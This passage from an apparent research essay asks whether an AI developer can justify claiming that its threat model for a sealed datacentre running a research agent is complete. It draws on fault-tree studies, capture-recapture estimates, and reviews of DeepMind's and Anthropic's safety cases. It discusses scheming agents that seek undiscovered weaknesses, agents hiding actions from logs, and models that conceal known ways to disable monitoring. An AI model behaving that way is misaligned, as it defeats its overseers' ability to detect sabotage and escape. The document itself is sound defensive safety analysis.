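| Students, full diagram | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full diagram | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

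The instructions had warned everybody that the branches probably didn't cover all possibilities, but the students still badly underestimated how much the diagram left out.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The study's figures suggest they did slightly better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students given the same diagram moved about 16%. The groups were small, but the difference is consistent with a later result in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, where people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still didn't adjust fully.

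Forgetting is only part of the explanation. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three possibilities: missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and the credibility of the experimenters' story affects the answers. Someone who thinks of a faulty ignition switch might count it as a battery problem if the diagram has no ignition branch. This confusion contributed, but failing to think of causes was a broad problem.

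In a second study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start. This result matters even more for a safety case, because a developer who leaves out a threat model could get a lower estimate of the total risk from the experts it asked to check the list.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail had little effect on people's perceptions, but splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important. If a developer gives each method of research sabotage its own branch, experts may give sabotage more weight than escape simply because it has more branches.

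The car experiments are not a perfect match for the datacentre. They measured how people divide up percentages, and experts who have to list causes from scratch may do better. But the mechanics had seen plenty of faulty ignitions, while experts on the datacentre would have to think of failures that have never happened. It would be prudent to give experts a description of the datacentre and show them the three categories only after they have written their own lists. A survey asking whether the three categories are complete would show them the categories first, so strong agreement would be weak evidence that nothing is missing.

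### What experts overlook

Slovic and colleagues list six kinds of problem that experts tend to overlook or misjudge. The examples are theirs, and the last column gives a possible equivalent in the datacentre.

| Overlooked | Example | In the datacentre |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Staff misread a reset warning and send the next question |
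| Limits of current knowledge | The insecticide DDT was in wide use before scientists considered its side effects | A new training method has an effect that no test measures |
| How the whole system works | Designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that losing pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls | A full disk stops the logging, and the checker reads an incomplete record |
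| Slow, cumulative effects | Scientists were slow to discover the damage from acid rain | Hundreds of papers each favour a slightly worse method |
| People's response to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Staff read papers less carefully because the agent is offline |
| One cause disabling several safeguards | One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | The debaters and the checker come from one model and miss the same falsehood |

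These anecdotes don't show how often experts make each mistake, because Slovic and colleagues chose them with hindsight, but they are still useful prompts for a second round. At Browns Ferry, one fire disabled five cooling systems because they shared cables. This example is especially relevant because Buhl and colleagues rely on several debates to catch a false paper, and those debates could also share a weakness.

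### Estimating what nobody found

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose team A finds 20 failure modes, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's failure modes. If it also found half of all the failure modes there are, then its 15 are half of the total, and the total is 30. As a formula,

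N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared items. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different failure modes, so about 5 are still missing.

Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they mark the fish they catch, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch. A common version for small numbers, the Chapman estimate, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 in this example. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as a catch. They used it on 13 review sessions, but nobody knew the true number of defects.

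The calculation assumes that team B is as likely to find a failure mode that team A missed as one that team A found. This is rarely true of people with the same training. Suppose there are really 40 failure modes. Twenty are familiar from textbooks and well-known incidents, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other twenty are unfamiliar, and the chance is only 10%. On average, each team then finds 16 familiar and 2 unfamiliar ones, and the lists share 13. The estimate is

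18 × 18 ÷ 13 ≈ 25

The teams have found 23 between them, and the estimate from the formula is that only 2 are missing, but 17 are. Although the teams never spoke to each other, the estimate is far too low because both found the ones that were easy to find.

Shared reading has the same effect. Of the eight people whom Buhl and colleagues thank for comments on the sketch, at least four wrote or co-wrote work it cites. That is normal in a small field, and these people are well placed to find mistakes in the argument. But two teams from that field would probably produce similar lists, and a developer could easily mistake the similarity for evidence that the lists are complete.

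Tests on software show the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method using data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also found that the estimates are too low because software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. A correction based on past experience improved the results, but a developer with a new kind of datacentre has none to use. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and that it needed more use in practice.

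The estimate can also be too high, because two teams may describe the same failure mode in different words. If the coordinator recognises only 5 of the 10 shared items, the estimated total doubles from 30 to 60. Items that aren't real failure modes also raise the estimate, because the other team is unlikely to list them.

Teams with different specialities can also inflate the estimate of how many failure modes exist. A hardware team and a machine learning team might find 20 and 15 failure modes with only 2 in common, which gives an estimated total of 150, but the low overlap mostly reflects their different jobs. A developer therefore has to choose between using different teams to find more failure modes and using similar teams to get a better estimate. For the datacentre, finding more should come first. A developer who also wants an estimate could use at least four mixed teams, each with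 one expert of every kind.

A related method estimates the chance that the next report will concern an undiscovered defect, using the share of past reports that concern defects reported only once. If 12 of 60 reports concern such defects, the estimate is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tested this on artificial data and found that the average estimate never fell below the true figure. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but the method assumes that users run into defects at random, whereas a scheming agent would look for undiscovered ones.

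*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to synthetic data to estimate how many entries are missing from AI agents' logs. In the datacentre, an agent that can hide an action from one log may well be able to hide it from another, which would again make the estimate too low.

Because few people understand both AI and a particular kind of harm, Murray and colleagues explore using language models to estimate probabilities, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi process in which language models played all the experts, which makes the results easier to reproduce. Models could also list failure modes quickly and cheaply. But lists from copies of one model may overlap almost completely even if they all miss the same failure modes. A model closely related to the agent might also leave out the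 routes that the agent would use.

### How AI companies use outside experts

Several AI companies say they consult outsiders. In its October 2024 policy on scaling up its models, Anthropic promised to seek input from outside experts while developing its assessments. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company's internal safety advisory group to ask for independent opinions. Meta's 2025 framework describes threat modelling with outside experts where needed.

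In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each framework on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company scored above 10% on finding previously unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for emerging ones, but none of the twelve described a process for finding them. Nine companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out.

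Companies did better at describing risks they already knew about. Meta published concrete threat scenarios, and xAI set out five steps by which somebody could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. But helping to build a threat model is different from checking the finished one. Anthropic stood out for mentioning outside validation, though only for the security of its models. It expected audits there to include an independent check of the threat modelling. In the datacentre, that check would cover theft of the weights but not false papers.

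Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. External reviewers have also examined particular safety cases. Still, helping to build a threat model is different from validating it. An expert who joins a company's workshop usually starts from the company's own description of the system and its own headings, and may miss anything they leave out. Having helped to write the threat model, the expert also has some reason to think it is good.

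Barrett and colleagues recommend asking people from outside the company to look for flaws in the safety case. For the datacentre, the developer could choose people who had no part in the original threat modelling and let them inspect the building and the export procedure before they read the list of threats. It could then count how many of the failure modes they identified were already on that list.

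## Whether a claim of completeness can be justified

Suppose the developer follows all of this advice. Engineers work through the datacentre with a structured method, outsiders write their own lists before they see the developer's, and every failure mode that either group finds is a case of research sabotage, malicious code or self-exfiltration. The developer now wants to state in its safety case that it has identified all relevant failure modes.

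Competent people looked carefully and found these failure modes, but that doesn't prove there are no others. Whether the developer can reasonably conclude that there are none depends on how likely the search was to find any others that exist.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Let p be the developer's confidence that its list is complete before an outside team searches the datacentre. Let d be the chance that the team would find something new if the list had a gap. If the team finds nothing new, the developer's confidence should rise to

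p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose the probability that the threat model is complete, p, is 50% before a team searches it for gaps. If the team finds none, that probability rises to 91% if the team's chance of finding an existing gap, d, is 0.9, to 67% if d is 0.5, and to 53% if d is 0.1. A team that would probably have missed a gap therefore provides almost no evidence of completeness, however long it works. A second team with the same training adds little.

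The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* judged Google DeepMind's test results by the same principle. They asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They published no figures, because the inputs were too subjective. Nobody knows d for the datacentre either, but a developer who thinks it is high is relying on four premises:

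1. The description that the team worked from matches the real datacentre.
2. The team knew how bad an outcome had to be to count as relevant.
3. The team could think of the things that the agent could do.
4. Nothing important has changed since the search.

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four are true. Barrett and colleagues met the same problem in a small fragment of a cybersecurity safety case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels where the parts involve judgements about the future.

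### Does the description match the datacentre?

People can look for threats only in the system they know about, and in 2026 AI companies were sometimes wrong about basic facts of their own systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing for eleven months. An analyst relying on the official description of either system would have started from a false premise.

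A description can also be too vague to search for routes to severe harm. DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. The routes to harm would be very different in the two cases.

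The best reply is that somebody can check a description against the system it describes, as with an STPA diagram. This is much easier for a sealed building than for Google. But what staff and contractors do on an ordinary night is harder to inspect than cabling, so an inspector would have to come back regularly, preferably without warning.

### How bad is relevant?

A developer can make any list complete by raising the threshold for harm. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, and in another paper it left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own definition, partly from the literature. They cite a New York law that counts the death or severe injury of more than 50 people as catastrophic, but they set their own threshold for deaths at 100. Their review would exclude a failure that killed 60 people and did little other damage, even though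 the law would count it as catastrophic.

The threshold also affects which causes people look for. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes from its main threat model for misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that most of the harm in the Hugging Face affair was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. A team looking for deliberate sabotage of safety research could have missed an AI system that damaged it by accident.

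However, a search for harms needs a severity threshold, because otherwise it would have to include harms as trivial as bad grammar in a paper and could never finish. A developer can make the threshold harder to abuse by setting it in numbers before the search starts and recording everything the searchers reject as too minor. An outsider can then check whether several rejected items would be serious together, or whether the developer moved the threshold after somebody found an awkward case.

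### Failure modes that nobody imagined

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a similar problem about science in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious rivals. Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted. They weren't careless or stupid, but they had no way of telling at the time that they had missed any.

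Completeness is harder to justify for the datacentre, because the agent may be the first to think of an attack that the threat model omits. If the agent is better at finding weaknesses than the people looking for them, their failure to think of an attack is poor evidence that the agent can't think of one.

In one small example, Anthropic had already searched its internal monitoring for weaknesses, but Mowshowitz notes that a METR staff member tested it and found several more. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. But since a new tester could still add to the list, it is probably still incomplete.

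Developers could use AI models to search for weaknesses, but the models might miss or conceal some. Anthropic knew of simple ways to disable its monitoring, and when it asked several models to guess the most important weaknesses, none mentioned these methods. That is reassuring if the models didn't know about them, though it also means they would have been poor searchers. A model that did know and wanted to use a weakness later would have given the same answer.

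Buhl and colleagues limit the problem by assuming that the agent is not extremely superhuman. A better reply is that searchers can sometimes rule out an attack without imagining it. An engineer who confirms that a file contains only plain text, for example, doesn't need to know what a hidden program would have done. This works for physical and digital routes but not for persuasion, because nobody can specify in advance which sentences will mislead a reader.

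### What changes after the search

A safety case may rely on a model lacking abilities that AI companies keep trying to give their models. DeepMind's case depended on its model lacking either stealth or an understanding of its own situation. The reviewers point out that this understanding is useful in a commercial product and that stealth draws on useful skills such as planning and creativity. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this expectation to anything measurable.

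Anthropic (2025) was more specific in its report on Claude Opus 4. It set out conditions under which the analysis would cover a later model, and found that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. This is a sensible way to deal with change if the conditions include everything that matters to the analysis.

A search of the datacentre should stay valid longer than a search of a model's abilities, because a more capable agent does not create new ways out of the building. But staff might start exporting first code and later trained models, and each new type of file would reopen questions that the search had settled. A more persuasive agent would also make plain text more dangerous, even if the building stayed the same.

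### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has a more general objection to safety cases, which is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to find it. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Both groups could use the same documents and tests, but someone arguing that the system is safe has less reason to follow up an odd result.

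The standard cautionary example is the RAF Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. It had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. It had a list of hazards, but the belief that the aircraft was safe had made finishing the work on them seem less urgent.

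Bloomfield and Rushby built Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this bias. It requires *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Developers therefore have to answer every defeater they find or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, so the safety case also records every objection raised against it.

This is a good answer to the Nimrod case, where nobody could have called 40% of hazards a negligible doubt. It works less well for the completeness claim, because a doubt has to occur to somebody before they can judge whether it is credible. The absence of credible doubts may mean only that nobody has thought of the next item on the list. Somebody also has to decide what "credible" means, and a company with an idle datacentre has a strong incentive to judge that the remaining doubts are not credible.

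In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that safety cases can't replace scenario building, because they don't aim to map the scenarios comprehensively or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. A safety case works back from the conclusion the developer wants to the evidence for it, while scenario building traces each step from a hazard to the harm. Touzet and colleagues want developers to build the risk models first and use them as evidence in the safety case.

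For the datacentre, that evidence would support the completeness claim directly. A reviewer could also use it to check whether anybody had traced, for example, a trained model from the export machine to the company's next product. But the scenarios don't prove completeness, since they can have gaps just as a list of threat models can. Starting from hazards mainly reduces the temptation to stop once the argument looks finished.

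### What DeepMind's reviewers found

The external review of DeepMind's safety case tested whether outsiders could find such gaps. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. They read the case separately before discussing it, mapped their own routes to harm and, as Leveson recommends, tried to show that the system was not safe.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had described three threat models (sabotage of code, research and decisions), but that "no completeness argument is provided". They also saw no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method to find hazards. One important premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind described the evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. Buhl and colleagues use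 a similar phrase to support their own completeness claim, but they present it as evidence that somebody still has to gather.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and didn't know whether the company had used the safety case to approve a model or only published it as research. They held it to the stricter standard for cases that support a decision. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, took part in the review, so its praise for that method isn't independent.

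The structured work also added less than one might expect. Reviewers, especially those with relevant experience, could already see many of the concerns when they first read the paper. When they returned to their early notes at the end, they found a few significant doubts that the structured review had not developed. One was that a model doesn't need to be stealthy if nobody monitors it effectively. A developer should keep the first rough lists as well as the final one, because reviewers can lose track of doubts they wrote down themselves.

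### METR's agreement on nine pathways

METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report was more favourable. METR agreed with the claim that low risk on each of the nine listed pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, and rated both the reasoning and the information as sufficient, its top grade. METR had seen unredacted drafts, received written answers and interviewed key employees. It was also willing to criticise. An earlier version of its review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version still had 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

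This is the closest thing to outside approval of a completeness claim for an AI system, but it approves a weaker claim than it seems to. Low risk on nine pathways can *indicate* low risk overall even if a tenth exists, as long as the tenth is unlikely to matter. Buhl and colleagues need the stronger claim that nothing relevant is missing.

Anthropic also had arguments that applied to every pathway, listed or not. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and METR agreed. A model with that weakness would probably fail at an unlisted tenth pathway too. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman describes how the team defended a few dozen small claims and then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway. The general claims made the safety case depend less on the list being complete. They would not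 help with the research agent, because its purpose is to work well for 12 hours.

Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that drafting the report and working with the reviewers had led it to "substantially revise" its threat models. A review is meant to prompt such changes, but they also mean that outside reviewers' agreement applies only to the analysis as it stood when they reviewed it.

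In March 2026, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, a record that a developer does not have before the datacentre's first run.

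### A separate term for unlisted risks

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic gave the possible gap in its list a place in the calculation. In simplified notation, the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment is

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

The first term covers misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of eight listed pathways. The second covers natural misalignment that does harm in some other way, and the third covers misalignment that somebody created on purpose. The equation is true by definition, like the division into legitimate and illegitimate outputs. Because it includes R(unlisted) explicitly, nobody can treat that risk as zero by overlooking it.

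Anthropic then argues that R(unlisted) is low, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". As critics read it, the argument is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight pathways. On that reading, Anthropic infers that the list is complete because the search was careful, and all four premises of that inference still need to be defended.

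Mowshowitz calls the list useful and necessary but not sufficient. He argues that Anthropic mostly takes the clearest form of a danger, explains why that form is unlikely and concludes that the danger as a whole is unlikely. Someone who reasoned this way about the datacentre would conclude that leaks are unlikely because there is no network connection, the most obvious way to leak data, and would overlook the paper that staff carry out twice a day.

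Machine learning researchers test a model on *held-out* examples, which it never saw in training, because good results on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. Mowshowitz makes the complaint more precise by arguing that the eight pathways would be good evidence about unknown dangers only if Anthropic had held them out in the same way. Anthropic knew about the pathways when it chose its safeguards, so success against those eight is little evidence that the safeguards would work against a ninth.

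A developer could test the datacentre's safeguards by having an outside team write down twenty failure modes and keep them from the people designing the safeguards. Once the design was finished, the team would check how many it stopped. If it stopped all twenty, the developer could be 95% confident that it would stop at least 86% of failure modes *of the kind this team thinks of*. Twenty successes are not much evidence against a disaster, and the agent may think of failure modes of a different kind. Still, the developer couldn't improve the result by adding items to its own list.

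The August report also allowed for uncertainty by rating the overall risk as low, although Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from the listed pathways was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating had previously been "very low" and that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the risk is at least low, and leans towards medium.

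### Claims that are easier to defend

If a developer can't justify a claim that its list of threat models is complete, it can still rely less on the list, in at least four ways.

| What the developer does | Where it helps most | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Limits what can leave the datacentre | Attacks that nobody imagined | Harm from what people do after reading a paper |
| States a residual risk | Gaps of any kind, by allowing for them openly | A figure with little evidence behind it |
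| Invites counter-arguments | Wrong descriptions and convenient thresholds | Blind spots that the critics share |
| Names events that reopen the analysis | Later changes | Events that nobody notices or acts on |

When the datacentre limits what can leave, the question becomes what can pass through the opening rather than what the agent could do. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all combined firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They think such guarantees are hard to get for AI, because nobody can establish a safety property by inspecting the inside of a large neural network. But a limit of 100 kilobytes of plain text is a property of the export machine, which engineers can test without understanding the agent. This makes limiting exports the most valuable of the four, though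 it also takes the most work, since staff have to rewrite any code they want to use.

A stated residual risk allows for whatever the limits miss. In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick similarly answered critics who said that no list of scenarios is complete by adding an entry for all unlisted scenarios and giving it a probability based on the available evidence, like any other entry. Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off for safety cases in general, in which a developer can claim with little confidence that a system poses no risk, or with more confidence that the risk is below some figure.

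The figure is hard to justify. Suppose the datacentre completes 1,000 runs without an incident from outside the list. By a standard calculation, the developer can be 95% confident that such incidents occur in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. But at a rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 runs would still be about 95%. The calculation also covers only incidents that somebody would notice, so a clean record can support a claim about crashes and visible break-ins much sooner than a claim about subtle sabotage. For incidents that might go unnoticed, the figure would be an expert's guess, and people in the car experiments badly underestimated "all other problems".

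Outsiders can also build a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three, arguing that the company relied too much on its test results, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than about the organisation around it. A counter-case is harder to dismiss than a list of separate doubts, because the developer has to find the step that fails. For the datacentre, one might argue that staff will trust the papers more every month, that the checks share the agent's blind spots, and that a false paper will therefore get through and do serious harm within two years.

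Outsiders can do this only if someone invites them and gives them access. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, the trust did not request one for the August report.

Finally, the developer can name events that will reopen the analysis. DeepMind's reviewers suggest including model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how people use the system and new information about threats. Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment. For the datacentre, the list might include a new file type, a larger size limit, a more capable model, an unexplained signal from the building, and an incident at another company that fits none of the three threat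 models.

Naming a trigger event is easier than acting on it when it occurs. Anthropic's policy called for a discussion of how certain new models would affect its latest risk report. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that Mythos Preview met this condition when outside partners first received access, and that the discussion appeared later than the policy required. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for such updates. A trigger event is more reliable if it stops the work automatically. For example, the export machine could block every new file type until an outside reviewer has approved it.

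With all four measures in place, the developer could replace the original completeness claim with something like this:

After each run, only a plain text file of up to 100 kilobytes can leave the datacentre, and only people read it. We know of no way for such a file to cause serious harm except through what its readers believe or do. We allow a 2% chance per year that there is another way, and we explain that figure separately. Outside reviewers have inspected the building and published their strongest arguments against our claim. If the file type, the size limit, the readers or the model changes, we will stop all runs and search again for other ways the output could cause harm.

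The 2% figure is invented, and a real developer might not be able to defend one that low. But a critic would know how to test each sentence of the claim. An engineer could try to get something other than text through the export machine, and an auditor could watch who opens the files. The claim also shows that most of the remaining danger lies in what the file's readers believe or do. No limit on the file can control that, so this part of the argument still depends on honest papers and careful staff.
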